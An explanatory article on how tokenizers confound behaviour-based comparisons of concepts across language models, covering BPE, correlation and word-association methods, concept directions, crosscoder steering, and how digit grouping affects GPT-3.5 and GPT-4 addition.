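# Tokenization as a confound when concepts are matched across language models by their behaviour

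## What is a tokenizer, and how can it make two models behave differently?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a passage, computes how probable each possible next piece is, adds one piece and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. The model receives and produces text in these pieces, called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and different families of models usually have different tokenizers.

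Researchers often want to know whether two models share a concept, for instance whether both represent numbers in a similar way. An easy method is to give both models the same questions and compare their answers. But each model's tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the network processes it, so the two networks may receive quite different sequences, and that alone can make the answers differ.

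### From text to tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first has to turn text into numbers. It could number whole words, but *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) points out that no word list is ever complete, because new names and technical terms keep appearing. Numbering letters needs only a short list, but *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) explains that the sequences become long and each unit carries little meaning. Most tokenizers fall between these two approaches. They use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to Barolo, which includes common words whole and rarer words only in parts.

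Each entry has a number, its token ID. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, "than" is 14813 and "thanks" is 27547. The network uses the ID to look up a row in a large table. The row is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. Later layers of the network then change the embedding based on the surrounding words, so "bank" after "river" ends up far from "bank" after "money". The lookup doesn't use a token's spelling, so the letters that "than" and "thanks" share don't by themselves make their embeddings similar. A model can learn how a token is spelled, but only from its training text.

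Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to cutting up words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Suppose the text contains only "the" nine times, "other" four times, "this" three times and "there" twice, and that the vocabulary starts with the 26 letters. The first four merges are then:

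1. t + h, which occurs 18 times, gives "th".
2. th + e, 15 times, gives "the".
3. the + r, 6 times, gives "ther".
4. o + ther, 4 times, gives "other".

The vocabulary now has 30 entries. A real tokenizer learns tens of thousands of merges. It splits new text by replaying the merges in the order it learned them (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021, *Between words and characters*). With these four merges, "mother" becomes m/other and "theme" becomes the/m/e. A tokenizer trained on a book about insects might well have made "moth" a token early on and would then produce moth/er, though neither split of "mother" reflects the word's meaning.

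Real vocabularies contain many such accidents. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thing". GPT-2 has the tokens "Th" and "ing", but its tokenizer splits the word into "T" and "hing" because its merge rules form "hing" before the rule that joins "T" and "h" can apply.

Before any merging starts, most tokenizers also split the text by fixed rules. Merges cannot cross these splits, and since one of the usual rules is to split at spaces, "New York" cannot become a single token however often it occurs. GPT-2 introduced a more elaborate splitting pattern, which among other things separates digits from letters. What happens inside a number then varies a good deal. GPT-3's tokenizer left it to the merges, with odd results: Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, mention that 710 may have a token of its own where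 711 has none. From GPT-3.5 onwards OpenAI's splitting pattern limited number tokens to three digits, as Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, note. Other developers split every number into single digits. (This choice, known as digit chunking, affects how well a model does arithmetic.)

The examples below show how three tokenizers split one word and one number. The tokenizers are Google's for Gemma-2, Mistral's Tekken, and OpenAI's for GPT-4o. The splits of the word and the rules for digits come from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026).

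| Text | Gemma-2 | Tekken | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dihydrogen | Di / hydrogen | D / ihydro / gen | D / ih / yd / rogen |
| 1337 | 1 / 3 / 3 / 7 | 1 / 3 / 3 / 7 | 133 / 7 |

Only the first tokenizer keeps "hydrogen" whole; the other two split it at different points. Gemma-2 and Tekken split the number the same way, while GPT-4o splits it differently. So whether two tokenizers are similar depends on the item. Token counts can vary widely for long, rare words. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

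A tokenizer of this kind always splits a given text the same way, and the result is called the canonical segmentation. Other token sequences can spell the same text. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "thanks" as a single token, but it also contains "tha", "n" and "ks", which together spell the same word. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of such alternatives for a string as short as "Hello, world", and the number grows exponentially with length. A sequence is canonical if turning it back into text and tokenizing that text gives the same sequence. The tokenizer produces only canonical sequences from the training text, so the network isn't trained on the alternatives, but it still accepts them as input. Giving a model the same text in one of these alternative segmentations is called re-segmentation, and it lets an experimenter change the tokens without changing any characters.

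### The model as f(T(s))

A little notation helps to keep the parts separate. Let s be a text, T the tokenizer and f the network, including its embedding table and the step that turns output tokens back into text. The model's response to s is then f(T(s)). Now take two models, A and B, and suppose that they respond differently to the same text:

f<sub>A</sub>(T<sub>A</sub>(s)) ≠ f<sub>B</sub>(T<sub>B</sub>(s))

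The tokenizers may differ, or the networks, or both, and the inequality alone does not tell which.

We generally can't isolate the tokenizer's effect by feeding B's tokens to A's network, because A's embedding table has rows only for A's tokens. The same ID will usually belong to an unrelated string in another vocabulary, as with ID 14813, which is "than" in GPT-2. Released models also differ in more than their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues warn against judging the tokenizers of Qwen 3 (from Alibaba) and Llama 3 (from Meta) by comparing the two models, since their training data, length of training and architecture also differ. They instead trained fourteen models that are alike except for the tokenizer.

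Here, a concept is an internal representation that a model uses for a category, property or quantity and that influences what the model does. Concepts belong to the network f. The tokenizer contains only a list of strings and some rules, so two models can segment text differently and still have the same concepts. Altıntaş and colleagues use the word "dogs" as an example. If a tokenizer splits it into dog/s, the network can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine this with the plural ending. If "dogs" is one token, the network receives the animal and the plural together. Both networks could still form the same representation of several dogs a few layers later.

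Sometimes a model has a concept, but the segmentation of the input keeps it from using the concept. This is an access failure. In the notation, f(T(s)) is wrong, but the same f responds correctly when it receives the same content as a different sequence of tokens. Without a correct response under some other segmentation, the wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the concept altogether.

### Two routes: at use and during training

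A tokenizer can affect a finished model at the moment of use by hiding information in a particular input. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on adding numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples before each problem. The model got 75.6% right when the numbers were plain strings of digits and 97.8% right when they had the usual commas. The tokenizer splits 8302080 from the left into 830/208/0, whereas commas force the grouping 8/302/080. The familiarity of commas does not seem to explain the gain, because spaces, full stops and even # signs in the same places worked about as well, and separators that kept the left-to-right grouping did not help. The network was the same throughout, so the plain digits caused an access failure, in which the model had the ability it needed but could not use it on about a fifth of the problems.

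The tokenizer also affects a model's behaviour through training. A network learns from token sequences, not raw text, so T helps determine f. If the vocabulary includes the string "hello", every "hello" in the training text reaches the network as one token. Otherwise, it is split into smaller tokens, perhaps he/llo. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much this difference changes the probability that the trained model gives to the string. A single model can't show the effect directly because it was trained under only one of the two conditions. Comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't would mix the effect with that of frequency, because strings get into the vocabulary by being frequent, and a model will predict frequent strings better anyway.

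They used the order in which BPE adds tokens to estimate the effect of a string having its own token. BPE's ranked list of tokens stops at an arbitrary length, say 32,000. Strings just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, except that only those above it got tokens, so a jump in probability at the cutoff estimates the effect of having one. Having its own token raised a string's probability by a factor of up to 17 in models with fewer than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and by a factor of about 2.7 in models with 850 million.

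Lesci and colleagues also prove that a network that had learned the language perfectly would give a string the same probability under any tokenizer. The effect they measured therefore comes from imperfect learning, and it might be even smaller in today's leading models, which have far more than 850 million parameters. It is also an effect on the probability of a string, which is quite different from an effect on a concept. Still, it shows that f depends on T. Two developers who used the same architecture and text but different tokenizers could end up with different networks.

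The two routes differ in whether changing the segmentation can fix the problem. If the trouble arises at use, a better segmentation can remove it. If the tokenizer has shaped what the network learned, no change to the input will undo that, and the two models may really have different concepts because of the tokenizer. The extreme case is a token that is in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text, so the network learned almost nothing about it. Both routes can also affect the same behaviour. GPT-3.5 learned to add while receiving long numbers in chunks from the left, and this presumably shaped the procedure that later did much better with chunks from the right. The experiment with the commas isolates the effect at use by holding f fixed, so it can't show what f would have been under another tokenizer.

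### False differences and false agreements

Suppose someone tests GPT-3.5 and a second model on a hundred long additions, all written as plain digits. GPT-3.5 gets 76 right and the second model gets 97. This gap could easily be mistaken for evidence that GPT-3.5 has a poorer grasp of addition or represents large numbers less exactly, but GPT-3.5 would probably match the second model if the numbers were written with commas. The false difference comes from the tokenizer, which is a confound here: a factor that varies along with the thing under study and can produce the observed result by itself.

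A shared tokenizer can also create false agreement between models. Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer instead of making a new one. Altıntaş and colleagues mention that Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and that the Pythia models and MPT-7B-8k both use the one from GPT-NeoX-20B. Sharing is more extensive within a single company. Roberts and colleagues list one tokenizer for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series, and one for the Qwen models from version 1.5 to version 3. Two models with the same tokenizer receive every text split into the same pieces. If the split hides the digits or letters that a question depends on, both models are likely to fail on the same items. An observer may then credit them with a common concept when their answers are alike only because of the tokenizer.

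Comparing only models that share a tokenizer, the most obvious precaution, is therefore less useful than it seems. If T<sub>A</sub> and T<sub>B</sub> are identical, different responses cannot come from different cuts and must come from f. But when the models agree, the shared tokenizer is a possible explanation, which it could not be if the tokenizers differed. It is harder to say how much of the agreement between related models arises in this way. The mechanism follows from how tokenizers work, but the lists of shared tokenizers show only where to look for it, not how large its effect is.

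## How are concepts matched across models through what the models do?

A network represents a concept in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. These numbers can't be compared one by one between models from different developers. For every token, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers, while a layer of Gemma-2-9B produces 3,584 and one of Mistral-Nemo 5,120. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same width, but the seventeenth number in one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other, because each network started its training from different random values. Token IDs can't be compared directly either, because they index separate vocabularies.

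The models share text as their input and output. Both accept the string "dog", and both return strings that a person or a program can compare. With many commercial models, outsiders get only text. Behaviour-based matching uses this text to pair a concept in model A with a concept in model B when the two are associated with similar behavioural profiles or have similar effects on output. A behavioural profile is a model's responses to a fixed set of test items, treated as a list of numbers.

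Concepts can be matched by correlating models' answers or collecting their word associations, which requires only text. Comparing the words that a concept promotes, or steering the models, also requires access to activations, though the output still determines what counts as a match. In every method, the network receives the shared string s as the token sequence T(s), so segmentation can change the result at at least one point.

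### Correlating answers to the same items

The simplest method gives both models the same items, writes down their responses as numbers and computes the correlation. If a<sub>i</sub> is A's response to item i, b<sub>i</sub> is B's, and ā and b̄ are the two averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)(b<sub>i</sub> − b̄) / √( Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)² · Σ(b<sub>i</sub> − b̄)² )

The correlation is 1 if the responses rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The formula subtracts each model's average and divides by its spread, so a model that generally gives higher scores than the other can still correlate perfectly with it.

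In an invented example, models A and B each give a confidence rating from 0 to 10 that a word names a chemical substance. B also rates whether the word names something found in a kitchen. A's tokenizer splits "Dihydrogen" into Di/hydrogen, as Gemma-2's does. B's splits it into D/ih/yd/rogen, as GPT-4o's does, and we suppose that B fails to recognise the word when it is split this way.

| Item | A: chemical substance | B: chemical substance | B: found in a kitchen |
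|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Salt | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Dihydrogen | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hope | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's average rating for chemical substances is 6, so its deviations are 3, 2, 4, −4 and −5. B's average is 4, with deviations of 3, 6, −4, −2 and −3. The products are 9, 12, −16, 8 and 15, which sum to 28. The squared deviations sum to 70 for A and 74 for B, so r = 28/√(70 · 74) ≈ 0.39. The same calculation with B's kitchen ratings gives 0.60. A procedure that picks the highest correlation would therefore match A's concept of a chemical substance with B's concept of a kitchen item. If B had recognised dihydrogen and rated it 10, the correlation between the two chemical profiles would have been 0.94, well above 0.60, and the procedure would have picked the right match.

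Such failures are unlikely to be spread evenly, because tokenizers tend to break up the same sorts of text, such as long technical words and numbers. One failure would hardly matter in a test with five hundred items, but a test of chemical concepts may contain dozens. One precaution is to use only items that both tokenizers split the same way.

### Word associations

Psychologists face a similar problem because they can't observe people's concepts directly. One of their solutions is to ask for word associations. If people respond to "dog" and "wolf" with much the same words, the two concepts are probably close together in their minds. Repeating this for many words gives a map of which meanings are close to each other.

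*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tried this on eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. It used 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to it. Each cue went through 313 such trials, so that every other noun appeared with it exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and had to produce five single words, 126 times per cue. Together, the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

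The responses go into a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. The raw counts would give too much weight to words that a model picks for almost any cue, so Schiekiera and colleagues replaced each count with

max(0, log[ P(i,j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ])

where P(i,j) is the share of all responses that pair cue i with response j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of that cue and that response. The value is above zero only when the pair occurs more often than the two shares would predict. The similarity of two cues is then the cosine of the angle between their rows, which is 1 if the rows have the same proportions and 0 if they have no responses in common. This gives a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix of similarities, whose rows and columns are words and not tokens. Two models with different tokenizers would produce matrices of the same shape, and one could correlate them entry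 by entry.

Schiekiera and colleagues used their matrices to compare each model's behaviour with its own hidden states (the activations inside the network). For each layer, they computed how similar the activations were for pairs of words, such as "dog" and "cat", and correlated these similarities with the behavioural ones over 500,000 pairs. They also tried three other points of comparison: the averaged hidden-state similarities of the other seven models, and word similarities from two older systems, FastText and BERT. The results below are averaged over models, layers and four ways of presenting the words.

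| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice probably did better than free association because its cues all share the same set of possible responses. Free associations scatter over tens of thousands of words, so two related cues may share few responses by chance.

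More surprisingly, a model's hidden states resembled those of other models more than they resembled its own behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, because averaging over seven models and all their layers removes noise that the behavioural data still contain. Even so, the correlation of 0.43 between a model's behaviour and its own internals suggests that comparing two models by behaviour alone can mislead. Their association matrices could differ a good deal while their internal similarities are much the same.

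Behaviour differed very consistently between models. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of the eight models a word's similarity profile came from. On words it had not seen before, it was right 99.96% of the time with forced-choice profiles and 58.7% with free associations, against 12.5% for guessing. Part of each model's signature reflects its internals, since forced-choice similarities slightly improved predictions of a model's hidden-state similarities even when the predictor already had the other models' hidden states. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much of the signature comes from training data, instruction tuning or the tokenizer.

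Tokenization can affect both the cues and the answers in this experiment. A tokenizer may split a cue into pieces that the network recognises less easily. For hidden states, the experimenters averaged over the pieces. They capped forced-choice answers at 10 new tokens and free associations at 25. Five words with commas fit easily into 25 tokens if each word is one token, but a model whose tokenizer needs three or four tokens for some words might run out, which would bias its usable answers towards words that split into fewer tokens. The effect is probably small here, because the nouns are common and 97.5% of the forced-choice associations and 98.8% of the free ones were usable.

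Segmentation might have affected one result. The match between forced choices and hidden states improved with word frequency, from 0.37 for the rarest third of words to 0.47 for the most common third. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to more reliable answers for frequent words. That is plausible, but tokenizers also split rare words more often, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

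### The words that a concept promotes

Researchers with access to activations can look for the concept inside each model first and use words only to compare what they find. They commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so adding more of this direction makes the concept more prominent in what the model writes. Passing the direction through the model's unembedding, the last step of the network, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the direction makes more likely. If a direction in model A and one in model B promote the same words, they presumably stand for the same concept.

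Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, collected such directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 matched pairs of stories in five languages. The two stories in each pair had the same setup, but in one of them a character might own up to a mistake and in the other cover it up. The researchers ran all the stories through a model, averaged the activations for each side, and subtracted one average from the other:

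v = μ<sub>concept</sub> − μ<sub>opposite</sub>

Whatever the stories have in common largely cancels out, and v is the direction for the concept. This was done for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the 20 words that each concept promoted most in each model were compared.

The lists had little in common. Their average Jaccard overlap, the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.028, against 0.001 for lists belonging to different concepts. Two 20-word lists that share one word have an overlap of 1/39, or about 0.026, so a typical pair had roughly one word in common. That is far above chance, but it would make a poor basis for matching.

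For the concept of instant gratification, Qwen's top words included "fast", "hurry", "immediately" and "instantly". Llama's included "fast" and "immediate", but also "apid", which looks like the end of "rapid", and the fragments "engo" and "eyh". Gemma's included "immediately" and "cepat", the Indonesian word for "fast". All three lists had "immedi". A person can see that the lists express the same idea, but counting identical strings misses most of the similarity.

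The relations between concepts agreed much better. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues listed how similar its direction was to each of the other 1,035 directions in the same model, then compared these lists between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, so a concept's neighbours came in almost the same order in all three models. This agreement was almost unrelated to how much a concept's promoted words overlapped (a correlation of −0.06). Comparing only the words would have made the models' concepts look very different, and would not have shown which concepts matched better.

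Some of the 0.987 may come from the stories. All three models read the same texts, and the two sides of a pair often used different words. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. To test this effect, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words of each with fillers such as "thing" and "place", and computed the directions in Qwen again. Eight of the ten directions hardly changed, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 to the originals. The directions therefore depend on more than a few keywords, though the models could still agree partly because the stories contain the same contrasts.

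Segmentation affects the word lists because the unembedding scores only tokens in the model's own vocabulary. If "rapid" is one token in model A but is split into "r" and "apid" in model B, no direction in B can promote "rapid" as a single token. Segmentation also affects the directions themselves, because each story's activations are averaged over tokens. A word that one model's tokenizer splits into four tokens counts four times in that model's average, but only once in the average of a model that keeps it whole.

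Scherbakov and colleagues partly checked this by keeping only English content words and treating words with the same stem as equal. The overlap rose to 0.055, against 0.004 by chance. This filtering removes many fragments and foreign words, but the overlap is still small, so fragments can't be the whole explanation. The models also promoted words from different languages and scripts, even though the stories were the same. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require scoring only strings that are single tokens in all three vocabularies, or comparing models that differ only in their tokenizers.

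Another way to avoid relying on a model's token vocabulary is to have the model generate text and analyse that text. Scherbakov and colleagues added concept directions to Qwen3-8B's activations and counted how often words typical of the concept appeared in its answers. Across 20 pairs, the share of such words rose from 1.87% to 3.99% at the strongest setting. But the size of the increase for each concept correlated only weakly (0.36) with a judge model's ratings of the steered answers. A text can express a concept without its most typical words, so there is a case for comparing what the texts mean.

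### Steering both models

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. To match concepts this way, researchers steer both models with what should be the same concept and check whether the effects are similar. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) turned this into a score in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They were looking for concepts that one model has and another lacks, mainly between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

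Their candidates came from a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activations of two models with a single list of features. A feature is a pattern that is active on certain kinds of text, and a shared feature has one direction in each model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to make everything shared, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct the activations of both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore set aside 5% of the features for Llama alone and 5% for Qwen alone. To test whether a feature really belonged to only one model, they used a procedure that does not depend on the crosscoder:

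1. They trained a linear map (strictly an affine one, a matrix plus a constant shift) to turn Llama's activations on a text into Qwen's as accurately as possible, and another for the opposite direction.
2. They used the map to translate the feature's direction from the model where they had found it into the other model.
3. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
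4. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared the answers and rated how similar the effects were, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical.
5. The exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating, so a 5 means that the effect did not carry over at all.

They excluded features that had no clear effect even in the model they came from, because a failed transfer would then be uninformative. They also checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

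One feature traced to legal language made both models talk more and more about "problems". It got a similarity rating of 5 and therefore an exclusivity score of 1. Another feature made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the exclusivity score was 5. A feature in Qwen that aligned its answers with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism also got the top exclusivity score of 5.

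Qwen probably has some concept of a floating island. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. A high exclusivity score means that a direction in one model has no direct linear counterpart in the other, which may still have the concept in some other form. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, similarly distinguish translating one model's representations into another's from finding concepts that correspond one to one. They prove that the two go together under idealised conditions, but in their experiments success at one did not reliably bring success at the other. The exclusivity score tests translation, so the second model may have a matching concept even when translation fails.

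Segmentation can affect the map in the first step. The map learns from pairs of activations, each taken where the two models have just read the same text, and when the tokens differ, someone has to decide which activations to pair. If Llama has already combined the pieces of a word at that point and Qwen has not, the map learns a wrong correspondence, and concepts that depend on such words will seem more exclusive than they are. Segmentation also affects steering, which adds the direction at every token, so a model that needs more tokens for the same sentence is steered more times per word. This probably matters less, because the judge was told to ignore the strength at which an effect appeared. The judge also compared the meaning of whole answers, so word fragments, which spoil word lists, are not much of a problem here.

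The scoring procedure leaves each model's segmentation as it is, so it can't show how many high scores are due to the tokenizers. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their crosscoder on a toy model where the right answer was known, but the toy model has no text or tokenizer. It consists of 2,048 artificial concepts, each a random direction. About 50 belong only to model A and about 50 only to model B. B's directions are a scrambled version of A's, to imitate a different architecture. Their crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model, and others were features that matched no concept.

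Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It is a worse tradeoff for deciding whether two models share a concept, because the error to avoid there is the crosscoder assigning a shared concept to only one model. The toy model produced such errors without any tokenizer, so even a perfect way of pairing tokens would not remove all of them.

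## Why does the grouping of digits change a model's arithmetic?

Arithmetic is convenient for studying segmentation because answers are clearly right or wrong, and an experimenter can regroup a number's digits without changing its value. Using commas to separate the digits into groups raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on long additions by more than 20 percentage points. The commas helped because the grouping determines whether the tokens of a question and its answer line up by place value.

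### Four ways to split a number

The tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 grouped digits using BPE merges, so two numbers of the same length could split differently. Most developers have since adopted one of three fixed rules.

| Scheme | 8302080 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learned pieces | varies with the vocabulary | GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 8 / 3 / 0 / 2 / 0 / 8 / 0 | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen3 |
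| Threes from the left | 830 / 208 / 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| Threes from the right | 8 / 302 / 080 | Trinity Large |

The rules for grouping digits in threes from the left and from the right are nearly the same. From the left, the tokenizer takes three digits at a time until fewer than three remain. From the right, it looks ahead and cuts only where the number of remaining digits is a multiple of three. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, implements the right-to-left rule this way.

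All three rules appear in open models from 2025 and 2026. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) looked up the largest number with its own token in the public vocabularies of common models. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 have tokens only for single digits, while OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 have multi-digit tokens. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3 still splits numbers mostly into single digits, and Olmo 3 mainly uses groups of three. OpenAI's open models from 2025 have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

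Grouping from the right is rarer. The tokenizers in *SuperBPE* use it, and so does Trinity Large, Arcee's open model with 400 billion parameters. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) cite Singh and Strouse's results as their reason. They first copied the splitting pattern from *SuperBPE*, but some documents with very long strings of digits took minutes to process. Their replacement cuts such strings into stretches of at most 510 digits, splits off one or two leading digits where necessary, and divides the rest into groups of three.

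Commercial tokenizers are harder to inspect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service on two Claude models in September 2026, adding the digits of a long number one at a time. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth, so these models apparently group digits in threes. The paper takes the grouping to run from the left but acknowledges that the counts can't rule out a segmentation that changes as the number grows. Grouping from the right is one such segmentation. An n-digit number needs n/3 tokens, rounded up, in either direction, so the counts show the size of the groups but not where they start.

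### One sum in two groupings

Singh and Strouse illustrate the difference with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The two groupings produce these tokens:

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Answer | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

In the right-hand column, the last token of every number represents units, the middle one thousands and the first one millions. The sum can therefore proceed token by token: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Other sums may need a carry between tokens, but each answer token still depends mainly on the two tokens above it.

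Grouping from the left breaks this correspondence. In the two seven-digit numbers, the first token counts ten-thousands, the second counts tens and the third counts units. Adding the tokens in pairs gives 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6, so the total is

1182 · 10,000 + 1153 · 10 + 6 = 11,831,536

The answer has eight digits, so its first token, 118, counts hundred-thousands, and its second, 315, counts hundreds. To produce 315, the network has to combine 1182 and 1153, the sums of two pairs of input tokens. The 3 is the last digit of 1182 plus the 1 carried from 1153, and the 15 is the middle two digits of 1153.

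If a number with n digits is grouped from the left, its j-th full three-digit token represents multiples of 10<sup>n−3j</sup>. A token's place value therefore depends on the number's length, and one extra digit in the answer shifts every group. If the number is grouped from the right, the j-th token from the end always represents multiples of 10<sup>3(j−1)</sup>.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, built a calculator into Llama-3.1-8B, a model that groups digits from the left. They trained a small module to read each number's digits from the network's activations and put them into a fixed row of slots for the calculator. Training went badly with the usual right-aligned layout, which always puts the units digit in the same slot. In that layout, the slots for the first token depended on how many digits followed it. Aligning the numbers at the left solved the problem, and the first token then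 always filled the first three slots.

### The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse used 90 random additions, ten for each combination of lengths (seven, eight or nine digits) of the two numbers. Each number takes three tokens when its digits are grouped from the left. They regrouped the digits with commas because OpenAI's interface accepted text but not tokens. The results below are for the March 2023 versions of both models, with eight solved examples in each prompt.

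| Model | Plain digits | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

On 90 problems, GPT-3.5 made 22 mistakes with plain digits and two with commas, while GPT-4 made 14 with plain digits and one with commas. More examples helped only a little. With one example instead of eight, GPT-3.5 got 68.5% of the plain sums right and 95.6% of those with commas.

Commas do more than regroup digits, so Singh and Strouse had to rule out other explanations. The familiarity of commas is unlikely to be the explanation, since # signs in the same places worked about as well.

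Another possible explanation is extra computation. The network runs once for every token, so separators give it more steps before it finishes the answer. Singh and Strouse tested this in two ways:

- They put commas in the left-to-right positions, as in 830,208,0. The prompt had exactly as many tokens as with the usual commas, but accuracy was often worse than with plain digits.
- They put extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. This lengthened the eight-example prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the 247 with commas. It did not bring accuracy near the level with commas either.

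Each test has a weakness. Commas in odd places are confusing in their own right, and GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" such numbers by adding zeros at the end. The spaces are harmless, but they add steps only in the question, not between the digits of the answer. Because the weaknesses differ, the two tests together make extra computation an unlikely explanation.

A further experiment had the model regroup the digits itself. The question had plain digits, but the examples showed the model copying the question with commas before answering it. GPT-3.5 then did almost as well as when the question itself had commas. Accuracy improved much less when the examples put commas only in the answer, without copying the question first. So GPT-3.5 could work out the better grouping from plain digits and use it, but only by writing the numbers out again, not internally while computing an answer.

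### The error in the fourth digit

GPT-3.5 was much more likely to make a mistake when the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added. To study its mistakes, Singh and Strouse made a separate set of 1,300 additions, 100 for each of thirteen combinations of lengths for the two numbers and the answer. In 900 of them, the answer was as long as the longer number, and GPT-3.5 got 844 right with plain digits, or about 94%. In the other 400, a final carry made the answer longer than both numbers, as in the worked example, and GPT-3.5 got only 33 right, or 8.25%.

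The number of carries in a sum had no clear effect on accuracy, although more carries make addition harder for people. The mistakes also did not come mainly from a preference for common tokens. When GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong token, that token was more common than the correct one in 56% of cases, only slightly more than chance.

Of the 367 failures on sums with longer answers, 365 had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the worked example, such an answer would be 11841536 instead of 11831536. Sometimes the fifth, sixth or seventh digit was wrong too. The wrong fourth digit was slightly more likely to be close to the right one, but otherwise it could be almost any digit.

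The probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to its possible answers suggest that it was guessing this digit. Singh and Strouse used entropy to measure how widely the probability was spread across tokens. A uniform guess among ten digits has an entropy of about 2.30, and GPT-3.5's was at least 2.06. The entropy was practically the same whether the model got the sum right or wrong, so even the few correct answers look like lucky guesses. A pure guess would be right 10% of the time, not far from the model's 8.25%.

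The mismatch between tokens first causes trouble at the answer's fourth digit, which begins the second answer token but has to come from the first pair of input tokens. This can't be the full explanation. The seventh digit has the same problem, since it begins the third answer token but comes from the second pair of input tokens, but GPT-3.5 got it wrong only some of the time.

Misalignment between the two numbers being added also seems to matter little. In 600 of the 900 easier sums, the numbers had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up when grouped from the left. Yet GPT-3.5 made only 56 mistakes across all 900. It had serious trouble only when the answer lined up with neither number. Singh and Strouse also suspect that a mismatch between question and answer causes the errors, but they did not identify the mechanism inside the network.

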